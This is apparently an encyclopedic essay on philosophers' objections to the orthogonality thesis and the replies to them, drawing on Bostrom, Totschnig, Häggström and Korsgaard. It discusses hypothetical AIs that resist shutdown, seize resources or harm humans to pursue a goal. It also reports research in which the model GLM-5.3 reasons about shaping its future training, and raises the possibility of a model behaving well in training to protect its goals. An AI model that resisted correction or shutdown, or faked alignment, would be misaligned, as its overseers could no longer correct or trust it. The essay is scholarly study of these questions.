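# Philosophers' objections to the orthogonality thesis, and the replies

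## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine what it ultimately wants. The standard example is a machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes far more intelligent than any human and uses that intelligence to turn the whole planet, including people, into paperclips. Defenders of the thesis think such a machine is possible because greater intelligence would give it better ways to make paperclips but no reason to want anything else. Some philosophers find the story incoherent. They argue that a mind able to outwit all of humanity would also be able to see that a world full of paperclips is worthless, and would stop.

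The dispute matters because the thesis is a premise in a well-known argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that nobody would need to worry about harm from a superintelligence (a system that greatly outperforms humans in almost every field) if it necessarily had good goals. The thesis does not establish the danger by itself, so the usual argument adds instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different ultimate aims would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

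### Bostrom's formulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which every point represents a possible agent. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means. The paperclip machine's final goal is to make paperclips, and buying steel wire is an instrumental goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental intelligence, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He leaves good judgment about ends out of the definition because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a superb planner can reshape the world whether or not it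 counts as fully rational. So he can accept Derek Parfit's claim that some preferences are irrational. He can even accept that some moral facts move anyone who fully grasps them, since a superb planner might lack the ability to grasp them.

A critic may suspect that the thesis is true only because of how it defines intelligence. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, reasonably replies that an agent able to build a shell around a star to capture its energy would be just as powerful if we redefined "intelligent" to exclude it.

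### Hume, and how the thesis could survive without him

An obvious objection is that a very intelligent agent would learn a great deal, perhaps including what is good, and that this knowledge would change what it wants. One reply draws on the Humean theory of motivation, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On this theory, beliefs cannot move an agent to act without some desire, so knowing what is good would not be enough to change what the agent wants. Pogge (2007) gives the example of believing that an action will give you pleasure, which can move you only if you also have a desire about that pleasure. Kant, as Holton explains in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, thought instead that merely judging an act to be right could be enough to motivate it.

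Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends two parts of the theory, that action requires desire and that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire is already among its premises. Bostrom's defense needs the second part. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes rationalists who accept that action always requires a desire but think beliefs can create desires without any earlier desire. For them, someone who believes that giving $200 to Oxfam is a moral obligation can come to want to give it, even with no earlier desire to do what morality requires. If an AI could acquire desires in that way, the objection would still stand.

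Philosophers have not settled whether beliefs can motivate action. The essay *Moral Motivation* points to people who want to do something but refrain because they judge it unjust. Bostrom therefore does not rely on Hume, and describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate.

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate. It learns that killing is wrong, feels some pull, and makes paperclips anyway.
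- The agent might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Engineers might build an optimizing system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, in which case no theory about beliefs and desires would apply to it.

Bostrom makes the objection harder to defend, though he does not show that any of these agents could exist. A critic of Hume has to hold that moral beliefs motivate, that they override every competing desire, that every sufficiently intelligent agent acquires them, and that every such agent has beliefs at all.

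### Qualifications

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that checking what they were would take the agent, say, twenty years each time.

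These exceptions do little to help a critic who finds the paperclip machine absurd, since "make paperclips" is a simple goal and has nothing to do with the machine's intelligence. Bostrom's footnote on engineering matters more in practice. He writes that almost every combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible, but it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

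### Why an agent would keep its goal

Nothing so far implies that the paperclip machine would go on wanting paperclips. For that, writers on AI risk rely on a separate argument. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, calls its conclusion the predominant view in the literature, and his name for the argument is the finality argument. It goes like this:

1. A rational agent judges every option by the final goal it has at the time of choosing.
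2. Replacing that final goal is one of its options.
3. An agent that replaces its goal will afterwards work toward something else, and so is less likely to achieve the old goal.
4. By the standard in step 1, then, replacing the goal is a bad option, and a rational agent will never take it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip maximizer that considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and because it has not yet changed goals, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. By that measure, keeping the old goal is nearly always better. In Arbital's version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that he would commit murders, which he now objects to.

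The "never" in step 4 is too strong, because step 3 has exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maximizer's source code and gives it an ultimatum. If the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Accepting would lead to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

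Bostrom's own version, which he calls goal-content integrity, already allows for an agent changing its final goals. He claims only that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect them, and other reasons can outweigh it. An agent might change its goals to become a partner others can trust, to satisfy others who care what its goals are, or because one of its final goals is to become compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and will almost never make a difference.

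*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a more radical objection. It argues that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't violate instrumental rationality, because once the goal is gone, the agent no longer has a goal it is failing to pursue. Even if this is right, being permitted to drop a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. When Häggström's machine makes that choice, it still judges its options by how many paperclips they would produce.

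The orthogonality thesis does not include the claim about stability, whether or not the finality argument succeeds. Bostrom's thesis concerns which agents are possible, while the finality argument concerns what happens to an agent over time, so either could hold without the other. If a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist but would soon abandon its goal, the thesis would be true and the finality argument would fail. If every possible superintelligence were kind, and stayed kind for the reason given in steps 1 to 4, the thesis would be false and the finality argument sound.

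### Armstrong's positive case

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong offers a longer defense of a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He says his claim is about possible states, not about how an agent changes.

Armstrong begins with agents that exist only in theory, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal its designer chooses. With a different signal, it would pursue a different goal just as well. No computer could run AIXI, though computable variants exist. Armstrong then imagines giving an agent of this kind the job of designing a physical machine that shares its goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal the design must fail, and that a highly motivated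 human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too, which Armstrong finds extraordinary.

The step is weaker than it looks. Arbital notes that the goals of AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can concern only functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and not objects in the world directly. And a critic who believes that real-world intelligence requires certain goals will expect the designer to fail.

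Armstrong next considers AIs of roughly human ability. He argues that if people can build these at all, they can build them with any goal that some human has had, including those of saints, serial killers and self-cannibals. Engineers could also give them goals beyond this range. One of his designs joins a capable program, whose overriding goal is to survive, with a crude monitor that erases it unless some measurable goal advances. The combined system pursues that goal because the program must advance it to survive.

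Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a system might narrow the range of goals it could have. A critic could claim that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals, which Armstrong calls Convergence. A weaker claim, Incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals no such system could have. Against Convergence, he points out that if designers suspected their systems would converge in this way, they would do everything they could to prevent it.

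He also describes an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI with some goal could ask the Oracle which action would best achieve that goal, the two together would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. So anyone who rejects the thesis must also hold that nobody could build an Oracle. This is probably his best argument, since an accurate forecaster seems much less exotic than a paperclip maximizer. Still, Armstrong concedes that his case is weaker against Incompleteness, which is all a critic needs. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AIs that people could build, not to have proved it.

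### What a critic would have to show

Critics of "the orthogonality thesis" are often attacking different claims, and an argument that damages one may not touch another.

**Possibility.** Bostrom's version of the thesis is about what could exist. Arbital puts it as the claim that at least one suitable agent exists in the space of possible designs. Refuting that requires an impossibility result covering a large class of goals. According to Dung, the critic must show that an agent cannot possess or acquire some problem-solving skills unless it already has particular final goals. Data on how AI models usually behave cannot show this. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports results that appear to challenge the thesis, on the ground that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But showing that an agent is unlikely does not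 show that it is impossible. Dung makes the same point about the view that a superintelligence would very likely be moral, though he allows that this view, if correct, would undermine the argument for existential risk.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish weak and strong versions of the thesis. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent cares about.) In the weak version, almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in some environment. In the strong version, almost any pairing is possible in any environment.

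Miller and colleagues reject the strong version with an example. Programmers grow afraid of their paperclip-making AI and might switch it off. A promise to behave would not convince them, since the AI would break it once it had nothing to fear. So the AI actually rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, because it expects to get more paperclips that way. Whether it does this depends on how intelligent it is, so intelligence and goals do not vary freely in that environment. Cases like this are enough to reject the strong version. To reject the weak one, a critic would have to show that high intelligence cannot be combined with a goal such as making paperclips in any environment, even one where the AI has no rivals to worry about. Miller and colleagues accept the weak thesis, and they say their analysis does not weaken the case for AI risk.

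Arbital defines the weak and strong forms differently. Its weak form is only the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. Its strong form adds that a paperclip maximizer needs no special twist or defect, and faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. A critic could refute the strong form by showing that such an agent must have a blind spot that keeps it from noticing that its goal is pointless, and that this blind spot makes it less capable.

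To refute the stability claim, a critic must show that an intelligent agent would give up its final goal in ordinary circumstances, not just under the threats, bargains and other special conditions that Bostrom and Häggström already allow. Totschnig attempts this by questioning the finality argument's assumptions about goals and values. Showing this would not refute the possibility claim. It would not be especially reassuring either, because an agent that could give up the goal of making paperclips could also give up the goal of protecting human welfare.

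How likely an AI is to have bad goals depends on how people build it. Bostrom says that a superintelligence which only wants to calculate pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, but this is an engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), by contrast, calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic". It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Applying this argument to AI would require showing that training ties learning to values in a similar way.

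In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a forecast of catastrophe requires AIs whose goals are drastically wrong, not just slightly wrong, and that the arguments for expecting such AIs are inadequate. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every human being tumors to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One conversation is weak evidence about final goals, though, because a system can produce the right moral answer without being motivated by it.

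*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion from the thesis. Training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. So if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing such a system that it won't seek power. To overturn this conclusion, a critic would need evidence that current training methods reliably produce good goals.

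## Whether a general intelligence would revise its final goal

Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal as that understanding develops, a capacity he calls full autonomy. He thinks the usual story about the paperclip maximizer is mistaken because the AI's understanding of the world keeps growing while its goal stays exactly as its makers left it.

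Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses its own actions on the road, even though somebody else decided what the car is for. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, the ability to "give oneself the law", as Kant put it. A fully autonomous agent could decide by itself to pursue knowledge, say, or justice. Totschnig officially claims only that nobody can rule out such an AI, whether or not anyone could build one today, but his conclusions depend on a much stronger claim.

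### Two objections Totschnig does not rely on

Totschnig first considers two objections to the finality argument that he finds inconclusive. One is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals. Someone may give up a political cause after many years and live for their family instead, and a machine might make a similar change. Defenders of the finality argument reply that such a person never had a truly final goal. Evolution and society gave humans a mix of drives, and different drives dominate at different times. Engineers can give a machine a single well-defined goal, so the argument would apply to the machine even if it doesn't apply to humans. Totschnig thinks this reply is probably right about some cases.

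The other objection is that reconsidering your goals seems to be a sign of intelligence, and that anyone who wanted to turn everything into office supplies would seem mad. Bostrom answers that an AI need not share human judgments about what is absurd. Totschnig agrees that we shouldn't imagine AI as being like us, but he points out that human intelligence is the only kind we know well, so it is hard to tell which of its features are peculiar to humans and which belong to intelligence in general.

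### Whether the meaning of a goal stays fixed

The objection that Totschnig considers decisive starts from what a goal means to the agent that has it.

1. An agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world.
2. An agent that learns from experience will probably come to understand the world differently.
3. So it will probably come to understand its goal differently.
4. Nobody can predict how a superhuman learner will end up seeing the world.
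5. So nobody can predict what it will end up doing, even if the wording of its goal never changes.

Totschnig's first example comes from Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). Suppose the AI has used up all the paper, and all the people who could clip it, to make more objects shaped like paperclips. Are those objects paperclips? If the shape is enough, they are, and the AI should carry on. If a paperclip has to be something that could clip paper, the AI made no paperclips in the last stage of its plan and ruined the ones it already had. An AI that reached the second conclusion would have a reason to keep some paper and some people rather than convert the whole universe, though perhaps not many people, or not in conditions they would choose. Totschnig doesn't say which answer is right, but he thinks it depends on the hard philosophical question of what determines a word's meaning.

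Engineers might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes without mentioning what the object is for. Petersen raises this possibility but puts little weight on it. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories too. The definition of a meter refers to light, a vacuum and the second, so if physicists turned out to be badly wrong about light, a goal stated in meters would need reinterpreting.

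To show what that would be like, he asks how we would handle a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. An example is an order to remove the phlogiston from a pile of iron. We can't carry it out as it was originally understood, because phlogiston doesn't exist. If we ask what whoever gave the order would have meant had they known modern chemistry, we might decide to let the iron rust, since the old chemists thought that metals lost phlogiston when they turned to powder, or we might decide that the person wanted something else entirely. Totschnig compares this to the long dispute over how to read a political constitution.

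It is less clear that reinterpreting a goal changes it. Someone who wants to bring their grandmother her favorite flowers, and learns that these are irises rather than lilies, will buy different flowers but still wants the same thing. An AI that discovers that unusable paperclips don't count is in much the same position. Totschnig concedes that defenders of the finality argument can say the goal "nominally" stays the same, but he thinks that for all practical purposes the agent is deciding its goal for itself. That is plausible in the phlogiston case, where the order leaves the agent to choose between readings, but not where the agent only finds out what would satisfy the goal it already has.

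How often an AI would face a choice like the phlogiston one depends on the form its goal takes. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis notes that a utility function gives a system a measurable quantity to maximize, while people ordinarily use "goal" for something more abstract. A function that counts objects of a certain shape will count unusable paperclips too, and the question of what paperclips are for never comes up. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that rigid, but isn't convinced that this rules one out.

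Even if all five steps hold, an AI that revised its concept of a paperclip could still fill the universe with something equally worthless.

### Whether an agent would drop a goal it cannot justify

Totschnig admits that the argument about meaning is speculative, because it depends on how far an AI's understanding of its goal would shift. He then offers an argument about validity that he considers incontrovertible.

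1. An AI with human-level or greater general intelligence would understand what goals are, as well as what its own goal says.
2. It would therefore know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle, and that a goal with no such basis is moot.
3. An agent that knows this will adopt only goals that seem valid in light of the values it recognizes.
4. Which values it recognizes depends on how it understands the world.
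5. So a general AI will judge for itself whether to keep the goal that people gave it, and may replace it.

The final goal a general intelligence would choose depends on where values come from, which philosophers have not settled. In a 2019 paper, Totschnig considered four positions on this question and argued that, on each of them, we should expect the AI to change its original goal.

- On the objectivist position, the AI would find values in the world.
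- On the Kantian position, it would find them through its own faculty of reason.
- On the evolutionary position, it would find them in the process by which it evolved.
- On the subjectivist position, they would come from its own will.

The evolutionary and subjectivist positions do not clearly imply that an AI would change its final goal. An AI's closest equivalent to evolution may be its training, which may be what made it want paperclips. If values come from the agent's own will, a machine that wholeheartedly wants paperclips already has all the justification it could need. The objectivist and Kantian positions look more promising for Totschnig, but the first requires moral facts that would motivate a machine, and the second requires values built into reason itself.

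The claim that every goal gets its authority from a higher value is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a final goal. If an AI makes paperclips to serve some further value, then making paperclips was never its final goal. Dennis considers such a system, whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which drops its lower goal of making paperclips once the world has enough of them. But the highest goal stays fixed, so Dennis expects Totschnig to say that the system lacks full autonomy. If the highest value also needed a justification, the AI would need a still higher value, and so on without end.

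The weakest step in Totschnig's argument is from seeing that a goal lacks justification to giving it up. People often keep a desire after seeing that it has no justification. Football fans can agree that nothing makes their team's victory more important than the other team's, and still want it badly. Totschnig could attribute this to human irrationality, but then he would be arguing the same way his opponents did when they attributed human changes of goal to a messy psyche.

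The two sides also seem to mean different things by "goal". Totschnig means a kind of norm, which an agent accepts or rejects, while Häggström means whatever an AI acts to achieve. A machine could agree that nothing justifies making paperclips, and so reject that goal in Totschnig's sense, but still have it in Häggström's. It would need only a goal in Häggström's sense to turn a planet into paperclips. Totschnig would have to show that a general intelligence can't have such a goal without also endorsing it, but his argument assumes this.

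Totschnig sums up his conclusion as "good news/bad news". The good news is that we needn't fear a paperclip AI "and similar monsters". The bad news is that we can't hope to keep an AI of human or greater ability under our control, like a genie in a bottle. The good news goes well beyond his official claim, which is only that full autonomy is possible. Some general AIs might still keep the goals their makers gave them, and one that chose its own goal might choose a terrible one. Early in the paper, Totschnig himself asks how confident we can be that a fully autonomous AI would respect human beings, but he never gives a reason for confidence. The bad news is easier to defend, because it requires only that we can't be sure what the AI will come to want.

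### Goals that change without any insight

Dennis also rejects the finality argument, but his reasons concern how agents predict and choose rather than wisdom about goals. To avoid every action that would change its goal, an agent would have to predict which actions those are. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself, so no agent has one, and an agent might change its goal by accident. Real systems also often don't maximize expected utility. They may take the first option that is good enough when time or memory is short, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected payoff. Dennis thinks systems like these might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

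Accidents don't refute the finality argument, which concerns what a rational agent would choose, but they do matter to anyone relying on an AI to keep its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states more exactly when self-modification is safe. It analyzes reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Dennis's accident-prone agent fails to anticipate those consequences. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have later could switch to a goal that is easier to achieve. So goal preservation depends on how an agent works, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

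Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about autonomy. An agent that always served the good of humanity, while adopting and dropping various shorter-term goals, would strike many people as fully autonomous even though its final goal never changed. Dennis also questions whether an AI has to discover its values for itself. If people could impose values on it and specify them accurately, they might get an AI that was both fully autonomous and friendly. That would undercut Totschnig's bad news, though accurate specification is a big assumption. The existing systems that Dennis describes mostly use values as limits. For example, one design for an autonomous weapon includes an "ethical governor" that can veto targets under the laws of war but can't change the weapon's goal.

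### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Totschnig's argument depends on the AI having general intelligence, while Bostrom defined intelligence as skill in finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that this difference ruins the standard argument for existential risk, which they reconstruct like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
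2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. They think it doesn't help to read both premises as being about general intelligence, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and we should expect a superintelligence to be able to do the same.

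Reading both premises as claims about instrumental intelligence creates a different problem. A chess program can play far better than any human and still be harmless, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its power supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could consider such things would not also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

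Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI risk suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose that it could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and is best avoided. The line between these thoughts looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

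Another of their examples supports their argument less well. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war, so she has only revised a means to that goal, which a paperclip maximizer would also do all the time.

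Müller and Cannon also read the orthogonality thesis as denying any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom doesn't need to deny that connection, because an agent could think hard about its final goal, understand every objection to it, and still keep it. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection changes what an agent pursues. They consider whether an AI might see what is right without being motivated to do it, but reply mainly that anyone who assumes this must defend it. They also allow that their argument may be wrong, and that purely instrumental AI could still do great damage.

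### Häggström's reply

Häggström denies that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. He can't think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. He then considers four possible reasons Müller and Cannon gave why a superintelligence might not come to act on better goals.

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that humans can.
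- It might be able to reflect on them but not do so. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals. How often it would think about its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
- It might reflect on its final goal but never revise it. He thinks this is nearly right, because the AI would judge any new goal by its current one.
- It might revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal just is what it acts to achieve.

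He does allow for goal changes in special cases such as the stronger AI's ultimatum, which the paperclip maximizer accepts only because it would get a mountain-sized heap of paperclips. So an AI can reflect on its final goal and even replace it using only instrumental intelligence. The example depends on how the AI makes decisions. Häggström says it works under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach partly meant to protect agents from this kind of blackmail.

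Häggström distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. The Go-playing AI, AlphaGo+++, could consider everything on Müller and Cannon's list. But a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, he argues, "negative utility" just means fewer wins. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is then false, and the AI is intelligent enough to reject it. This argument works only if words such as "utility" and "better" refer to the agent's own goal, and Häggström admits that a critic could insist on an objective meaning.

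The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximizing AI couldn't look beyond its narrow goal, see that preserving ecosystems is a better one by some more fundamental measure, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paperclip maximization as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

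This answer protects the finality argument from any counterexample, because whenever an agent gave up a goal on reflection, Häggström could say that the goal had not been final. But it doesn't help settle whether advanced AIs would have final goals of this unchanging kind, which is then the question that matters. Häggström concedes "a bit of circularity" here. He assumed that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending. That assumption would be in doubt if any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and obey them.

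His reply still answers the charge that the argument for existential risk is invalid. He describes an agent that can reflect on its goals and still wants only paperclips, and Müller and Cannon don't show that such an agent is impossible. But he doesn't show that reflection would leave most goals unchanged. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, he allows for a middle case in which an AI's goal drifts during reflection and settles at one of a limited number of stable points. People would then have some influence over where the goal settled, because they could choose where it started, but they couldn't give the AI just any goal and expect it to last.

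### AI models that reason about their own training

Totschnig wrote in 2020 that existing machines seemed to confirm the finality argument only because they understood so little. A self-driving car's model of the world covered road traffic and stayed fixed while the car operated, so the car could not come to doubt its goal. Today's language models have a far broader understanding. They can discuss ethics, and some reason about how training might change them.

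Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describe an example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models, although nobody had prompted it to and the tests didn't mention training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations and factored that into its decision.

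So Totschnig's description of narrow machines is out of date, and GLM-5.3 has at least some of the self-understanding that his argument about validity requires. But Højmark and Newman don't report that the model rejected a goal because it found the goal unjustified. The behavior looks more like goal-content integrity, since the model seemed to be protecting goals it already had. It apparently thought its developers wanted it to have those goals, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change its goals.

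The report is also weak support for the finality argument. The reasoning appeared only occasionally, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 has a final goal in Bostrom's sense. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from training that rewarded the model for high scores, during which it learned to think about how its work would be judged. If so, the model may have picked up the habit because it led to higher scores, not because it concluded that a rational agent should protect its goals.

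## Whether rational agency brings moral commitments

Totschnig thought an AI might find its values in its own faculty of reason, among other places. The idea comes from Kant, who held that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to a moral law, whether they notice it or not. If Kant was right, a fully rational agent couldn't have just any final goal. A paperclip maximizer that killed people for raw material would be reasoning badly, much as if it had contradicted itself.

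The philosopher David Chalmers applies Hume's and Kant's views of rationality to machines. On Hume's view, a system can value anything, however intelligent and rational it is, while on Kant's view, a fully rational system is also fully moral. If AIs design successively better AIs, and rationality grows along with intelligence, a Kantian should expect a morality explosion to accompany the intelligence explosion. Chalmers warns that later systems might then reject as irrational the values people gave them. He also doubts that the Kantian can simply assume the link between intelligence and rationality, since Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers sympathizes with Hume's view, though he isn't certain.

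An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) sides with Hume more firmly, calling it ridiculous to expect programs made to fight wars, exploit stock markets or win chess games to all want the same things. But Kantians don't have to expect this. They claim only that reason rules out some goals, and people who accept the same moral law still want very different things.

### Korsgaard's argument

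Christine Korsgaard has given the best-known modern argument for this claim. It starts from the fact that people can think about their own desires.

1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. To answer, the agent needs a principle for choosing among its desires.
3. It gets that principle from a description of itself that it values, which Korsgaard calls a practical identity. A woman might think of herself as an artist, a mother or a citizen, and each of these gives her reasons.
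4. She needs some identity of this kind because she is a reflective being, who couldn't act at all without one.
5. So if she treats anything as a reason, she must value being a reflective being. Korsgaard calls this valuing her own humanity.
6. Other people have the same nature, so she must value it in them as well.

Korsgaard acknowledges that the early steps of her argument show only that an agent must act on some law, which is what she means by the categorical imperative. The moral law requires much more, namely principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist can satisfy the first requirement, and so can someone whose only principle is to follow the desire of the moment. It seems that a machine whose principle is to turn everything into paperclips can satisfy it too.

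At step 5, the argument starts to produce a value that nobody chose. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) say this step assumes that whatever makes other things valuable must itself be valuable. That isn't true in general. Medicine would have no value if nobody ever got sick, but sickness isn't valuable. Korsgaard replies that valuing humanity is part of the activity of valuing, so she doesn't need the general assumption.

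Korsgaard admits a gap in step 6. Consistency may force a torturer to accept that his victim's humanity gives the victim reasons, but not that it gives the torturer any. To close the gap, she argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. Suppose the victim asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The torturer can't hear this as mere noise. He realizes that he would resent it and would think that whoever was doing it ought to stop, and by understanding the question he has accepted that he and his victim are both people.

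This might move a human torturer, but it is hard to see why it would move a paperclip maximizer. The machine could fully understand the question and answer, without resenting anything, that it would rather not be dismantled because then there would be fewer paperclips. Korsgaard considers an egoist who says that people's responsiveness to each other is only a deep fact about their psychology. Even if her answer works for humans, engineers don't have to give a machine that psychology.

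Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports a near-consensus that nothing substantive follows from a theory of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. Samuel thinks this misses the point of Korsgaard's project, which is to explain why moral facts have a grip on us that facts about numbers don't. Samuel instead proposes that being an agent partly consists in standing in relations of mutual recognition with other agents. This may well be a better account of human morality, but it offers no protection from a machine that recognizes nobody, which could still run factories without being an agent in Samuel's sense.

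### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard offered a counterexample to Korsgaard. As Petersen summarizes it, a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering seems possible. He could examine his goal as carefully as anyone and endorse it. If he is possible, it is hard to see why a machine that wants only paperclips would be incoherent.

Sharon Street, who thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with, accepts that Caligula would have reasons to torture people. Kantians don't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of their replies. In one, Korsgaard argues that Caligula is mistaken by his own standards, because valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity, but that he may never realize this if he reflects badly or doesn't know enough. A superintelligence would have neither limitation, so if Korsgaard is right, it should be the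 first to notice the mistake. But her reply assumes step 5, which anyone who finds Caligula coherent already doubts.

In the other reply, Stephen Engstrom grants that we can conceive of a coherent Caligula, but he rules one out by appealing to general facts about moral sensibility, how much people depend on each other, and their need to coordinate. These sound like facts about humans, and they might not hold for a machine powerful enough to do without anyone's cooperation.

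Real evildoers raise a related problem for Korsgaard, who has to explain how they can act at all. She answers that bad action is still action, but defective, just as a badly built house is still a house. It fails to make the person a unified author of what they do. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, finds this strange because people who do evil often plan it carefully and may be fully unified. Korsgaard also allows that a person can choose the wrong law to live by, such as honor or obsession. Pauer-Studer objects that this is inconsistent with her argument that an autonomous will must follow the moral law.

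Pauer-Studer's solution is to treat the categorical imperative as a basic rule of the practice of morality, not of agency as such. Someone can move a pawn wrongly once and still be playing chess, but not if they keep doing it. Similarly, a person can break moral rules and remain a moral agent, but not if they reject morality altogether. This account allows for bad people, but it also allows for the paperclip maximizer, which can be an agent without ever having taken up the practice of morality.

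### Agents and shmagents

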